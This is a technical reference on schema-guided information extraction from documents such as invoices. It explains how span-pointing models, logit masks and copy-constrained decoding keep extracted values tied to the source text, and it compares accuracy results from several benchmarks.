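# Extraction limited to source text: span prediction and copy-constrained decoding

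## What it means for an extracted value to come from the document

Information extraction turns documents written for people into records that software can use. A company that receives invoices from hundreds of suppliers needs the same few entries from each, such as a number, a date and an amount, whatever the layout. Language models now do much of this work by generating text, so they can produce an invoice number that appears nowhere on the invoice. Some extraction systems prevent this by restricting their output to text that occurs in the source document. How useful this restriction is depends on what it means for a value to "come from" the document, and people use that phrase in several senses.

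*ExtractBench* (Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual form of the task schema-guided extraction. A system receives a document and a schema, and returns structured data along with evidence, the place in the document where it found each value. The schema is a list of fields, each with a name, a type (text, number, true-or-false) and a plain-language description of what belongs there. The output is a JSON object, which pairs names with values in plain text. The same schema applies to every document of a type, so a given document usually contains information the schema doesn't cover and sometimes lacks a value for one of the fields. The correct output for a missing value is null, JSON's marker for an empty value.

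A small invoice will serve as the example throughout:

> Invoice 0417, 3 March 2026. Payment due within 30 days. Consulting: 12 hours at €150. Travel: €240. Bill to Brno. Ship to Brno.

With a schema of seven fields, the correct output is:

```json
{
  "invoice_number": "0417",
  "invoice_date": "2026-03-03",
  "due_date": "2026-04-02",
  "total": 2040,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "shipping_city": "Brno",
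  "purchase_order_number": null
}
```

### Kinds of value

These seven values stand in quite different relations to the text.

| Field | Kind of value | What it rests on in the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice number | verbatim | "0417" |
| Invoice date | reformatted | "3 March 2026", rewritten in the ISO order of year, month, day |
| Due date | computed | the invoice date plus "30 days" |
| Total | computed | 12 × €150 + €240 |
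| Currency | classified | the sign "€", matched to a code from a fixed list |
| Shipping city | verbatim, but the string occurs twice | the "Brno" after "Ship to" |
| Purchase order number | absent | nothing |

A verbatim value matches a span of the source character for character. A span is a stretch of text defined by its start and end offsets. Counting from zero, "0417" in "Invoice 0417" is the span from 8 to 12. Even a field this simple can be extracted incorrectly if the schema's author types the invoice number as a number. JSON does not allow leading zeros in numbers, so the system can at best return 417, which is a different identifier.

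The date, the due date, the total and the currency code are inferred values: correct, yet not substrings of the source. Besides reformatting, computing and classifying, a system may have to draw a conclusion. Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, give the case of two paragraphs, one calling Hal Ashby an American film director and the other calling Ciro Ippolito Italian, with a true-or-false field for whether the two share a nationality. The answer is false, and no span contains it. (The invoice packs every kind of value into a few lines, so its proportions are no guide to those of a real archive.)

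Whether a value counts as verbatim or inferred depends partly on the schema. If the field's description asked for the date as printed, "3 March 2026" would need no reformatting. Scoring involves a similar choice. Singh and colleagues require an exact match, so "United States" is wrong where the reference answer is "American", however close the meaning. Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026), in an unrelated benchmark also called *ExtractBench*, allow a different measure for each field, with exact match for identifiers, some tolerance for quantities, and sameness of meaning for names.

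They also distinguish omission, where the output lacks a value that the document contains, from hallucination, where the output gives a value but the correct entry is null. A system abstains when it returns null instead of a value, which is the only correct response for the purchase order number.

### Tokens, scores and the logit mask

A language model handles text in tokens, which are short strings, often a word or a piece of one. Its vocabulary is the fixed list of all the tokens it can produce. To write the next token, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every entry in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If z(t) is the score of token t, then

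p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, either the likeliest or one drawn at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. The document influences the result only through the scores. Having "0417" in view makes the tokens of "0417" likely, but every other token keeps some probability, since the exponential of a finite number is never zero.

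A logit mask prevents the model from writing forbidden tokens, however highly it scores them. Before the software picks a token, it sets the scores of the forbidden ones to minus infinity. This makes their exponentials, and therefore their probabilities, exactly zero. The allowed tokens then share all the probability in the same proportions as before.

Most developers encounter this mechanism as a way to enforce a schema. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how the provider first converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for which strings are well formed. After each token, the software masks every token that the grammar doesn't permit next. For example, the grammar permits an opening brace at the start of the output, but not once the model has written `{"val`. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises valid JSON, the right type in each field and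 no missing required fields, except that the model may refuse the request or the output may break off at its length limit.

### Why a schema-valid output can still hold an invented value

The provider builds the grammar from the schema, without looking at the invoice, so a rule for a text field admits any text and a rule for a number admits any number. An output with a total of 1950 and a purchase order number of "PO-0417" would pass every check the schema makes possible. OpenAI notes that the model may still make mistakes within the values, and Google's *Structured outputs* tells developers to validate values themselves and to prepare for "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect outputs".

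Such errors are hard to see. In one example from Singh and colleagues, the source supports "country music artist", but the output has "American country music artist". In another, meeting participants discuss a product for people aged 15 to 35, but the output gives the target age as "25 to 35". Both values have the right type and sound plausible, so a reader would have to check the source to find the error.

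Fixed lists help with only part of this. For the currency field, the author of the schema can supply an enumeration of permitted codes, which Google recommends for classification. The mask then keeps out a made-up code like "EURO", but "USD" is on the list too, and nothing in the grammar makes it the wrong choice for an invoice in euros. (Even the spelling is not quite safe: Anthropic warns that a value may come back with different capitals from those in the list.)

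A schema can make matters worse when a value is absent. Suppose the model has just written the name of the purchase order field and gives null a score of 4, an opening quotation mark a score of 1, and all other tokens scores low enough to ignore. By the formula above, null gets about 95 percent of the probability. Now suppose the schema types the field as text and does not allow null. The mask removes null, the quotation mark's probability rises from about 5 percent to 100 percent, and the model has to write a string. It may write an empty string, "N/A", or "PO-0417", all of which conform to the schema.

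The remedy is to declare the field as text or null, which the schema's author has to remember to do. OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, requires every field to be present in the output, so this union of types is the only way to make one optional. It also warns that the model can hallucinate while trying to fit the schema if the input is unrelated to it. Anthropic allows fields to be left out, but it limits a request to 24 optional fields and 16 with union types, because both make compiling the grammar take a lot of computation. A long form with many entries that may be blank can exceed these limits. Even when the schema allows null, the model still has to choose it over text.

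### Four claims inside the word "grounded"

People who want more than a valid schema usually say they want grounded values. "Grounded" covers at least four claims, and a system can satisfy some of them while failing others. A designer can enforce two of them by construction, meaning the system cannot produce an output that violates them.

Occurrence is the weakest claim. It means that the extracted string appears somewhere in the source. For a document D and a value v, there must be offsets s and e such that the characters of D from s to e are exactly v. "0417" passes this test, but "PO-0417" and 2040 fail, even though 2040 is correct. 417 passes although it is wrong, because those three digits appear inside "0417". Short strings often match by accident in this way. Models that write freely sometimes return text that is nowhere in the input, often enough that *Strategies for Span Labeling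 with Large Language Models* (2026) counts such cases as a separate error type. Occurrence can be enforced by limiting a system to selecting spans of the source, or by using a logit mask that admits only tokens that continue such a span. Under either restriction, the system cannot return "PO-0417".

Position is the claim that the system has identified where in the source the string occurs. This adds little for "0417", which occurs only once. "Brno" occupies both the span from 108 to 112 and the span from 122 to 126, so the string alone does not identify which occurrence is meant, a problem called occurrence ambiguity. Adding two number fields to the schema for the offsets does not enforce position, because the model generates those numbers like any other values, and the grammar would accept 500 and 504 for a document of 127 characters. To enforce position, a system must derive the offsets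 from the way it produces the value. In *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026), the model copies out the entire input and places labelled markers around spans, so the software can calculate each offset from how much text has been copied. Commercial interfaces do not always let developers combine source locations with structured output. For example, Anthropic has a citation feature that links answers to passages in supplied documents, but a request that combines it with a JSON schema returns an error.

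Selection is the claim that the span is the right one for the field. A system that returns "240" as the invoice's total has made a selection error, because the string occurs at a known position but is the price of the travel. Zhang and colleagues list this kind of mistake among the common failures in business documents, where many dates, identifiers and amounts look alike. Selection errors can also go unnoticed. If the system takes the shipping city from the words "Bill to Brno", the value may be correct by luck, but the same method will fail when the billing and shipping cities differ. No construction guarantees correct selection in general. A designer can narrow the candidates, say to strings that look like dates, but if two or more remain, the model still chooses between them using learned scores. Štulc and Drchal make the same distinction between locating a span, which their constraint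 does, and choosing it, which they leave to the model.

Support means that the document gives sufficient grounds for the value. A correctly selected verbatim value is supported automatically. For an inferred value, support is the only test, because the document has no span that matches 2040, only spans for the values it is derived from. The grounds also tend to include assumptions. The due date of 2 April is correct if the 30 days run from the date of the invoice rather than its receipt, and the total is correct if no tax is to be added. I expect most bookkeepers would accept both assumptions, but nothing in the invoice confirms either.

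Support is also hard to enforce, with a partial exception for calculated values. Wang and Wu (2026), in *PAGR*, a mathematical framework for retrieval systems, sort statements into those that a source directly supports, those that follow from them by declared rules, and hypotheses, which include anything a language model merely proposes. In their terms, "0417" is directly supported. The total can count as derived if a program, not the model, multiplies hours by rate and adds the travel costs. This guarantees the arithmetic, but not that 12, 150 and 240 were the right values to select. Wang and Wu add that no derivation can establish that the source itself is correct, so every system discussed here has to assume it. If the supplier overstated the travel costs, a good extraction still returns "240".

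Authors use the word "grounded" for different combinations of these conditions. Zhang and colleagues count a field as grounded only if the value is correct and the system also points to the right place on the page. Singh and colleagues call a value grounded if the context supports it, without requiring a location, so they can apply the term to a true-or-false answer. A vendor who advertises "grounded extraction" may mean only that the value appears somewhere in the document.

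### Three designs

The systems compared in the rest of this reference connect the value to the text in three ways. In pointing, a span-pointing head (an output layer that scores positions in the input instead of words in a vocabulary) selects a start and an end, and the software extracts the text between them. In constrained generation, the model writes token by token under a logit mask that holds it to the source. The mask either admits only continuations of some stretch of the document (copy-constrained decoding) or makes the model reproduce the whole document with markers around the spans (constrained tagging). In generate-then-verify, the model generates freely and a separate step checks the values against the source. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) uses this approach, checking the syntax of the output, the presence of each value in the scanned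 text and the arithmetic between fields.

On the invoice, pointing and constrained generation can supply the invoice number and the shipping city. They can also return null for the purchase order number if the designer has given them a way to abstain. They can't fill in the other four fields without further processing. A model that writes freely can fill in all seven fields correctly, but it can also invent a purchase order number, such as "PO-0417", that isn't on the invoice.

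## Models that point to a span instead of writing text

A pointing system chooses positions in the document and leaves the copying to software. Vinyals, Fortunato and Jaitly introduced the underlying design in *Pointer Networks* (2015), for geometry and not for text. One of their tasks was to find the convex hull of a set of points, meaning the points that a rubber band stretched around the whole set would touch. The answer is a list of input points, so the number of possible outputs depends on the input, whereas an ordinary output layer has a fixed vocabulary. A network could write out coordinates instead, but these need not match any of the given points exactly. A pointer network computes a score for each input item j at each output step i:

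u(i, j) = v · tanh(W₁e_j + W₂d_i)

Here e_j is the vector that represents item j, d_i is the state of the network at step i, and v, W₁ and W₂ are learned weights. A softmax then turns the scores into a probability for each input item. With 50 points, the network found exactly the right hull in 72.6 percent of cases, compared with 38.9 percent for a similar network with a fixed output vocabulary. A version trained on sets of 5 to 50 points could also process sets of 500. It found the exact hull for only 1.3 percent of these larger sets, but it still selected only from the given points.

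Researchers in reading comprehension, where a system answers questions about a passage, soon adopted pointers. *Neural Machine Reading Comprehension* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) calls the task span extraction when the answer must be a span of the passage. The model needs only two pointers, one to the first token of the answer and one to the last. Well-known models such as Match-LSTM, BiDAF and R-NET worked this way. Extracting a field from an invoice is the same task, with the field's description in place of the question.

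### The start-and-end head

*Choose Your QA Model Wisely* (Luo, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2022) describes the simple form that later became standard. The input is the field description, a separator and the document. An encoder, a network that reads the whole input at once, produces a vector h_i for each token i. This vector also depends on the surrounding tokens, so the two occurrences of "Brno" get different vectors, one influenced by "Bill to" and the other by "Ship to".

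The head itself consists of two learned weight vectors. One gives each token a start score, s_i = w_start · h_i, and the other an end score, e_i = w_end · h_i. Two softmaxes over the positions in the document turn the scores into probabilities:

P_start(i) = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_k)

P_end(j) = exp(e_j) / Σ exp(e_k)

The software then searches for the pair (i, j) with the highest product P_start(i) × P_end(j), considering only spans whose start does not come after their end and whose length does not exceed a maximum. The training loss is −log P_start − log P_end at the correct start and end, so it falls as the model gives those two positions more probability.

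For the invoice number, suppose "0417" has a start score of 5 and an end score of 4, "2026" has a start score of 2 and an end score of 3, and all other scores are low enough to ignore. The start probabilities are then about 0.95 for "0417" and 0.05 for "2026", and the end probabilities are about 0.73 and 0.27.

| Start | End | Extracted text | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0417 | 0417 | "0417" | 0.70 |
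| 0417 | 2026 | "0417, 3 March 2026" | 0.26 |
| 2026 | 0417 | none, since the end comes first | 0.03 |
| 2026 | 2026 | "2026" | 0.01 |

The first row scores highest, so the software looks up which characters the token covers, 8 to 12, and copies them from the source. The extraction therefore also gives the answer's position in the source. The head can start and end a span only at token boundaries. If the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, kept "€150" in one piece, the head could not return "150".

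The search takes little compute for a document this short. If every word, number and punctuation mark counts as a token, the invoice has 34 tokens and 595 spans whose start is no later than their end. Limiting spans to five tokens leaves 160.

### Returning null

The model's probabilities add up to 1 over the document, so some span ranks highest even when the document has no value for the field. A schema that forbids null similarly forces a model to return a value. Pang, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *HAS-QA*, point out that a model trained only on paragraphs containing the answer will give a high probability to a span in a paragraph that doesn't contain it.

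The usual remedy is to reserve position 0, before the document, for "no value". Training examples with an absent field label this position as both start and end, so the model learns to give it high scores in such cases. The null score is s_0 + e_0, the sum of the position's start and end scores. Adding scores ranks spans in the same order as multiplying their probabilities. The system returns null if the null score exceeds the best real span's score by more than a threshold τ. Suppose a document has no purchase order number, the best candidate is "0417" with a combined score of 4.5, and the null score is 6.0. With τ = 0 the system correctly returns null. With τ = 2 it returns "0417", which is a selection error. The designer has to set τ using labelled documents, because raising it reduces missed values but increases spurious ones.

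The pointer model in *Neural architectures for open-type relation argument extraction* (Roth, Conforti and colleagues, 2018) estimated the probability that a sentence contained an answer before selecting a span. It returned nothing if this probability was 0.5 or less.

### When start and end belong to different candidates

The simple head scores starts and ends independently, so when two candidates are about equally likely, as with the shipping city, the most likely start and the most likely end can belong to different candidates. For example, the start probabilities might be 0.52 for the billing "Brno" and 0.48 for the shipping "Brno", while the end probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55.

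| | End at billing "Brno" | End at shipping "Brno" |
|---|---|---|
| Start at billing "Brno" | 0.23 | **0.29** |
| Start at shipping "Brno" | not allowed | 0.26 |

The best allowed pair starts at one candidate and ends at the other, so the system returns "Brno. Ship to Brno". This span does appear in the source, and each half of the head made a reasonable prediction. Pang and colleagues describe a similar case in a passage about camels, where the answer to a question about humps ran from one "fat" to the next.

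A length limit catches some of these errors. Many of the reading models that Pang and colleagues reviewed discarded answers of more than eight words, but "Brno. Ship to Brno" has only four. A tighter limit would remove it but might cut off long company names.

A better fix is to make the end depend on the start. The model chooses a start i, then computes P_end(j | i), the probability of each end given that start. If ending on the same "Brno" as the start now gets 0.97, whichever "Brno" that is, the joined span drops to 0.52 × 0.03, or less than 0.02. Pang and colleagues' model does this by feeding the chosen start position into the calculation of the end. When they removed the length limit, its answers still averaged about 1.8 words, close to the true average of 1.9, whereas the answers of a model with independent pointers grew longer and less accurate. Conditioning doesn't determine which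 candidate is right, though. With the numbers above, the system now returns the billing "Brno" at 0.50 over the shipping one at 0.47.

*MaP* (Luo, Shi and colleagues, 2020) took the idea further and computed a separate set of end probabilities for every possible start. For 512 tokens this means 262,144 values, so only a sample of them was calculated during training. Combining this method with its mirror image, which chooses the end first, raised exact matches on the question-answering benchmark SQuAD from 81.2 to 82.1 percent with the BERT encoder. The gain is small, perhaps because most SQuAD passages have one obvious candidate. An invoice with two addresses and several amounts gives a model more chances to mix them up.

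### Scoring whole spans

Another approach represents each candidate span as a single vector and classifies it as an answer or not, instead of predicting starts and ends separately. A span running from one "Brno" to the other gets its own low score. Because each span has its own probability, several can pass the threshold, or none, so the model can handle lists and absent fields without a reserved null position.

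The difficulty is that wrong spans far outnumber correct ones. Roth and colleagues limited candidates to five tokens, which covered 98 percent of the answers in their data, but nearly all the remaining candidates were wrong. With one of their encoders, the model learned to reject every candidate until they doubled the weight of correct spans in the loss.

*GLiNER* (2023) made span scoring work for categories that the user names at run time. It computes a vector S_ij for the span from i to j and a vector q_t for the description of type t. The score is the dot product of the two, mapped to a value between 0 and 1 so that it can serve as a probability. *GLiNER-BioMed* (2025) explains that in the standard version, a single encoder reads the type descriptions and the text together. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a variant that encodes the descriptions separately and stores the results, which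 saves computation when many documents use the same long list of types.

Zaratiana, Pasternak and colleagues (2025), in *GLiNER2*, extended the design to schemas. Three fields for the invoice might look like this in their notation:

```
invoice_number::str::Number that identifies the invoice
amounts::list::Prices stated on the invoice
currency::[EUR|USD|CZK]::str
```

The first field returns one value and the second returns a list. The third is limited to a fixed set of values, like an enumeration in a JSON schema, so it can return the inferred value "EUR" but doesn't guarantee that the invoice supports it.

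The model has 205 million parameters and runs on an ordinary processor. On CrossNER, a test of recognising names and terms in five specialist fields, it reached an average F1 of 0.590, against 0.599 for OpenAI's much larger 2024 model, GPT-4o. F1 combines precision, the share of returned items that are correct, with recall, the share of correct items that the system returns. An earlier GLiNER model that only recognises entities reached 0.615. Zaratiana and colleagues did not test the extraction of structured records, because they knew of no established benchmark for it without task-specific training. The CrossNER scores are therefore only indirect evidence of how well the model would fill in an invoice schema.

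### Tagging tokens and generating positions

A start-and-end head returns one span per field, so it can't fill a field that asks for all the amounts. Token tagging can return several spans because it labels every token as inside or outside the answer. On the invoice, the tokens of "€150" and "€240" are labelled "inside" and all others "outside", and the software extracts each unbroken run of "inside" tokens as a span. With only two labels, adjacent spans would merge, so many taggers add a third label for the first token of a span.

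Labelling each token in isolation can leave gaps in the middle of a span. A conditional random field, a standard method for labelling sequences, reduces this by scoring the labels as a whole. The total for a sequence of labels y is

Σ A(y_i, y_{i+1}) + Σ score(i, y_i),

where the second sum measures how well each label suits its token, and A holds learned scores for moving from one label to the next. If switching from "inside" to "outside" and back within three tokens is rare in the training data, such a sequence scores poorly.

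Roth and colleagues compared the methods on sentences from Wikipedia, with facts from the database Wikidata as the answers. With a recurrent encoder, which reads a sentence token by token in both directions, F1 was 81.9 for tagging with a conditional random field, 79.6 for scoring whole spans and 79.0 for pointing to start and end. The order changed with other encoders, and the differences were mostly small, so these results don't establish that tagging is better in general.

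The decoder of the original pointer network can also return several spans. It outputs positions one after another until it chooses a stop symbol, and each choice can depend on the previous ones. For the two amounts, it would output 19, 20, 24, 25 and stop. Each number is a position selected by a softmax over the tokens of this document rather than written as text, so the decoder cannot produce position 500 for a text of 34 tokens. The order of the outputs needs a convention, since 24, 25, 19, 20 describes the same two spans. In one of their geometric tasks, Vinyals and colleagues found that training worked less well without a fixed order.

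### Training when only the value is known

All these methods learn most easily from examples that mark the position of the correct span. Company archives rarely record these positions. An accounting system may record that the goods on invoice 0417 went to Brno, but not that the evidence is at characters 122 to 126. A developer can search the invoice for the recorded value and treat each match as a label. For the total, the search finds nothing, because "2040" isn't in the text. For the shipping city, it finds two matches, one of them in the billing address.

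In the three question-answering datasets that Pang and colleagues used, the answer string occurred between four and seven times per paragraph on average. They tried four ways of turning these matches into a training signal and measured the share of exactly correct answers on one dataset:

| Probability that training increases | Exact match (percent) |
|---|---|
| that of the first match | 37.2 |
| that of a random match | 34.1 |
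| the sum over all matches | 42.3 |
| that of the match the model currently finds likeliest | 43.2 |

In the last two, the model's own predictions determine which occurrence it relies on. This helps, for example, when most invoices in an archive have different billing and shipping cities. On those invoices, the recorded shipping city usually occurs once, after "Ship to", and the model learns to select the city there. When an invoice has "Brno" in both places, the model already gives the one after "Ship to" a higher probability, and training on the most likely match raises that probability further. If nearly all customers ship to their billing address, the archive has few examples that would correct a model that favors the wrong occurrence.

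*Attention-guided Generative Models for Extractive Question Answering* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2021) reports a different ranking. Using the first match worked slightly better than using the likeliest, and labelling every match as correct worked worst, which the paper attributes to an "extremely noisy" signal. The two rankings can be reconciled. Labelling every match pushes the model to give all of them high scores, whereas the sum can be high even if one match has almost all the probability. The first match came from passages that a search system had already sorted by relevance. The order of addresses on an invoice doesn't indicate relevance, and here the first "Brno" is the wrong one.

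### Pointing without a new head

A general language model has no span-pointing head, but its attention weights can serve a similar purpose. In an encoder-decoder model, which reads the input with one network and writes with another, the decoder gives each input token an attention weight whenever it writes a token. Xu and colleagues started the span at the input token that got the most attention when the model wrote the first token of the answer, and ended it at the one that got the most when the model wrote the last, which added no parameters. With the smaller version of BART, a 2019 model, the spans were exactly right for 80.0 percent of SQuAD questions, the same as the written answers. With the larger version, the spans were right for only 62.9 percent until the training also rewarded attention to the correct positions, which raised the figure to 85.5 percent.

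The two outputs sometimes disagreed. When asked how many Cracker Barrel restaurants there are in the United States, one model wrote 639, a figure it had memorised from an older version of Wikipedia, while its attention was on the 645 in the passage. On two larger question sets, 6.2 and 11.2 percent of written answers did not occur in the supplied passages. Xu and colleagues replaced only those answers with the attended span, which increased the share of correct answers by about half a percentage point in their best model.

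Commercial interfaces generally don't expose attention weights. A developer can still have the model return a label for a piece of text and let software fetch the text itself. If each sentence of the invoice had a number, the answer for the shipping city would be 6, and the software would retrieve "Ship to Brno." That settles which "Brno" the model means, but it returns more than the value, so a further step has to isolate the city. Identifiers for larger chunks work the same way, with coarser results. If the schema lists the valid identifiers as an enumeration, the logit mask also rules out a sentence 7. (Asking for character offsets would be more precise, but language models often miscount characters.)

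Placeholders are more exact. Before calling the model, the software finds candidate strings, for instance with a pattern that matches numbers, and replaces each with a short label. The invoice might then begin "Invoice NUM_1", and the model would return NUM_1 for the invoice number. The software then replaces the label with "0417", so the model cannot drop the leading zero. This works only if the software found the value before calling the model.

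Wang and Shen (2025), in *Hybrid OCR-LLM Framework for Enterprise-Scale Document Information Extraction Under Copy-heavy Task*, tested two methods of this type on 400 synthetic documents with Chinese names and 18-digit identity numbers. In one, a model with about 7 billion parameters returned the coordinates of table cells, and a program read the cells. On Word files, this method achieved an F1 of 1.0 and took 0.3 seconds per document. Having the model write out all the values was just as accurate but took almost 14 seconds, since it had to generate every digit.

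The second method used placeholders for the identity numbers and reached an F1 of about 0.97 on Word files and spreadsheets. Its errors were mainly selection errors, in which the model matched a number to the wrong person. Both methods depend on the text the model receives. On images, cell coordinates gave an F1 of 0.997 with one text-recognition program, but 0 with another that lost the table's layout. These documents were tidy and repetitive, so the scores are weak evidence of performance on invoices from hundreds of suppliers.

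### Accuracy compared with models that write

In an early comparison, Luo, Hashimoto and colleagues tested models that point to an answer against models that write one, using twelve question-answering datasets and models with 110 to 406 million parameters. Every answer was a span of the source, which suited pointing. Pointing models did better on short texts and on kinds of text absent from their training. On the six datasets used for training, writing models did better once the question and passage together exceeded about 600 words. The results also depended on the base model. Writing beat pointing with the encoder-decoder model T5, but pointing was clearly better with BART when it was trained on one dataset at a time.

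One difference came from T5's vocabulary, which lacked many accented letters. When T5 wrote its answers, it produced "Skodowska-Curie" for Skłodowska-Curie and "Katy Museum" for Katyń Museum. On answers with rare characters in unfamiliar datasets, the T5 model that wrote answers had an F1 of 59.3, compared with 85.2 for the one that pointed to a span. A pointing model copies "ł" from the source even if its vocabulary lacks the letter. Current language models are far larger and can usually represent any character, so the 2022 rankings are mostly of historical interest.

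In a more recent comparison, *ACL-Verbatim*, Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026) applied VerbatimRAG, an open-source system that answers questions only with passages copied from its sources, to more than 100,000 research papers on language processing. The system first retrieves chunks of papers that seem relevant to a query, then an extractor selects the spans that answer it, if any. The extractor they trained, a token tagger with 150 million parameters, reads the query together with a chunk and labels each token as evidence or not.

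Its training labels came from a language model, Qwen 3.6 35B, which marked evidence in about 21,000 pairs of queries and chunks. For the test, the researchers themselves annotated 100 pairs, made up of 20 queries with five chunks each. They judged 47 chunks relevant and 53 irrelevant. The competing language models received a prompt asking for verbatim evidence, and the scores count overlapping words:

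| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token tagger, 150M parameters | 65.4 | 45.4 | 53.6 |
| GLM-5, the best of the language models | 44.5 | 53.8 | 48.7 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B, with the prompt used for the training labels | 39.4 | 57.4 | 46.7 |

The tagger outscored the model that had produced its training labels. It found less of the evidence but returned much less irrelevant text, partly because it abstained more often. It returned nothing for 60 of the 100 chunks, compared with 35 for one version of Mistral Small, another of the language models.

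A five-point lead on 100 pairs is not decisive. The test queries were also synthetic, and the researchers compared different probability thresholds for their tagger on the same pairs, which may have inflated its score. The comparison included none of the leading closed models. The result still shows that a small pointing model can compete with much larger ones on a task it was trained for.

It is less clear how well this would carry over to fields such as an invoice number, where one extra word makes the value wrong. Only 27 percent of the tagger's spans lay entirely within a passage the annotators had marked, compared with 53 percent for GLM-5. Recski and colleagues also discarded any span shorter than ten characters, to remove stray fragments. That is sensible when the answers are sentences, but it would discard "0417" on the invoice.

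## Decoding restricted to substrings of the document

Copy-constrained decoding gets verbatim values from an ordinary language model, without the extra layer and training that a span-pointing head needs. While the model writes a field's value, a logit mask removes every token that would turn the value into a string the document doesn't contain.

### Free, select and copy

Semin, Dušek and Kasner describe a simple version, LogitMatch, in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models*. The software is always in one of three states. In the free state, the model writes without restriction, or under the schema's grammar. When the model opens the quotation marks of a field that must hold source text, the software enters the select state, and the model must write a token that occurs in the document. The software then enters the copy state, where the model can either continue with the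 text that comes next in the document or close the quotation marks, which returns the software to the free state.

In the copy state, the software has to keep track of every place the copied text could have come from. If a field asks for the travel price and the model has written "€", the source could be "€150" or "€240". Software that followed only the first match would rule out "240". Let D be the document, D[a : b] its characters from offset a up to b, and w the text written in the field so far, with length |w|. The software needs the set of positions that directly follow an occurrence of w:

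P = { p : D[p − |w| : p] = w }

A token t is allowed if D[p : p + |t|] = t for at least one p in P. After "€", P contains 81 and 95, so "150" and "240" are both allowed. If the model then writes "2", only position 96 remains. The whole procedure looks like this:

```
state = FREE
while the output is unfinished:
    scores = model(prompt + output)

    if state == FREE:
        allowed = tokens that the schema's grammar permits
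    else:
        allowed = {t : D[p : p+len(t)] == t for some p in P}
        if state == COPY:
            add the closing quotation mark to allowed

    scores[every token not in allowed] = -infinity
    t = pick a token according to scores
    output = output + t

    if state == FREE:
        if t opens a field that must hold source text:
            state = SELECT
            P = {0, 1, ..., len(D) - 1}
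    elif t is the closing quotation mark:
        state = FREE
    else:
        P = {p + len(t) : p in P and D[p : p+len(t)] == t}
        state = COPY
```

Suppose that the model has just written the name of the invoice's shipping city field and that it writes "Brno" as two tokens, "Br" and "no".

| State | P | Allowed | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | none | null or an opening quotation mark | opening quotation mark |
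| select | 0 to 126 | any token that occurs in the invoice | "Br" |
| copy | 110, 124 | "n", "no", "no.", closing quotation mark | "no" |
| copy | 112, 126 | ".", longer tokens that match ". Ship to Brno.", closing quotation mark | closing quotation mark |

The model can't write "Prague", and after "Br" it can't continue with "atislava". But when the field closes, P still contains two positions. The model may well have chosen the city because of the words "Ship to", but the output doesn't record which occurrence it used. The method therefore guarantees that the string appears in the invoice, but doesn't identify its position. It doesn't guarantee sensible boundaries either. In the last step, the model could have continued to "Brno. Ship to Brno", the same joined span that a carelessly implemented pointing head can return. The mask allows all 8,128 non-empty spans in the invoice, including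 "Brn" and "ue within 3".

The model can abstain only in the free state. To abstain on the purchase order number, it must choose null before it opens the quotation marks. In this version, the select state doesn't allow an empty string, so once the model has opened the quotation marks, it will return some piece of the invoice, perhaps "0417".

### Soundness and completeness

A mask can fail by allowing invalid strings or by blocking valid ones. *ChopChop* (2025), a paper on constraining the meaning of a model's output as well as its form, defines constrained decoding as sound if every string it produces satisfies the constraint. It is complete if every string that satisfies the constraint has a nonzero probability of being produced.

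The loop above has both properties for the constraint "a non-empty substring of D". It is sound because every position in P follows an occurrence of the text written so far, and the software allows a token only if the document has that token at one of those positions. The extended text therefore occurs too. Completeness depends on the vocabulary. LLGuidance's *llg go brrr*, which explains the design of a widely used engine for constrained decoding, notes that tokenizers include every single byte as a token. The model can therefore spell out any substring byte by byte if it has to, and the mask leaves each of those tokens some probability. (This assumes that the software draws tokens at random. If it always takes the likeliest token, it returns the same string every time.)

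*ChopChop* describes a monitor that checks, at each step, whether the text so far can still be extended into a valid output. For substrings alone this check is trivial, because the beginning of a substring is itself a substring and the model could close the field at once. A second condition makes the check harder. Suppose the invoice number must be a substring of the invoice and also have exactly four digits. A mask that only checks each step against the document would let the model start with the "1" of "12 hours". After "12" the invoice has a space, so the model could neither add a digit nor close the field. The monitor must therefore allow only beginnings that lead to a four-digit substring, here "0417" or "2026".

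### Why the constraint needs the document

No grammar that providers compile once from a schema and reuse for every document can express "this string occurs in the document". Engines such as LLGuidance use context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as brackets. A parser for such a grammar needs only a stack, where the last bracket opened is the first to close. Copying needs the opposite order, because the first character of the original must also come first in the copy. Štulc and Drchal point to the textbook proof that the language of all strings ww, where w is any string, is not context-free.

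The difficulty disappears once the document is known, because a single document has a finite number of substrings and even the simplest kind of grammar can describe a finite set. But the software has to build a new constraint for each document instead of reusing one for all invoices.

Current engines support this. XGrammar's *Lark Grammar*, the manual for one engine's grammar notation, describes a substring constraint that takes the document's text as part of the grammar. For the last two sentences of the invoice, it could look like this:

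```
start: "{\"shipping_city\": \"" city "\"}"
city: %regex {"substring_chars": "Bill to Brno. Ship to Brno."}
```

XGrammar adopted this notation for compatibility with LLGuidance, whose source files include substring.rs, as listed in Docs.rs' *llguidance 1.7.4*. The constraint accepts the empty string, so here a model can write an empty pair of quotation marks, which the application could treat as an abstention.

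A second form, substring_chunks, takes a list of pieces and never splits one. From the pieces "abc", "de" and "fg", it accepts "abcde" but not "ab" or "cde". If a developer splits the invoice into words, spaces and punctuation marks, the model can no longer return "Brn", or 417 without its leading zero. But if "€150" is one piece, the model can't return "150". A third form would split the text into words itself, but XGrammar doesn't support it yet.

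Developers who run open models can use these constraints because LLGuidance works inside serving programs such as vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. Those who use a model through a provider's API are limited to what the provider exposes. OpenAI switched its Structured Outputs feature to LLGuidance in 2025, but that feature takes a JSON schema, and JSON Schema has no keyword for "substring of this text". Developers who want to write the mask themselves need access to the model's scores. Semin and colleagues could not apply LogitMatch to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini because they lacked that access.

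### Finding the allowed tokens quickly

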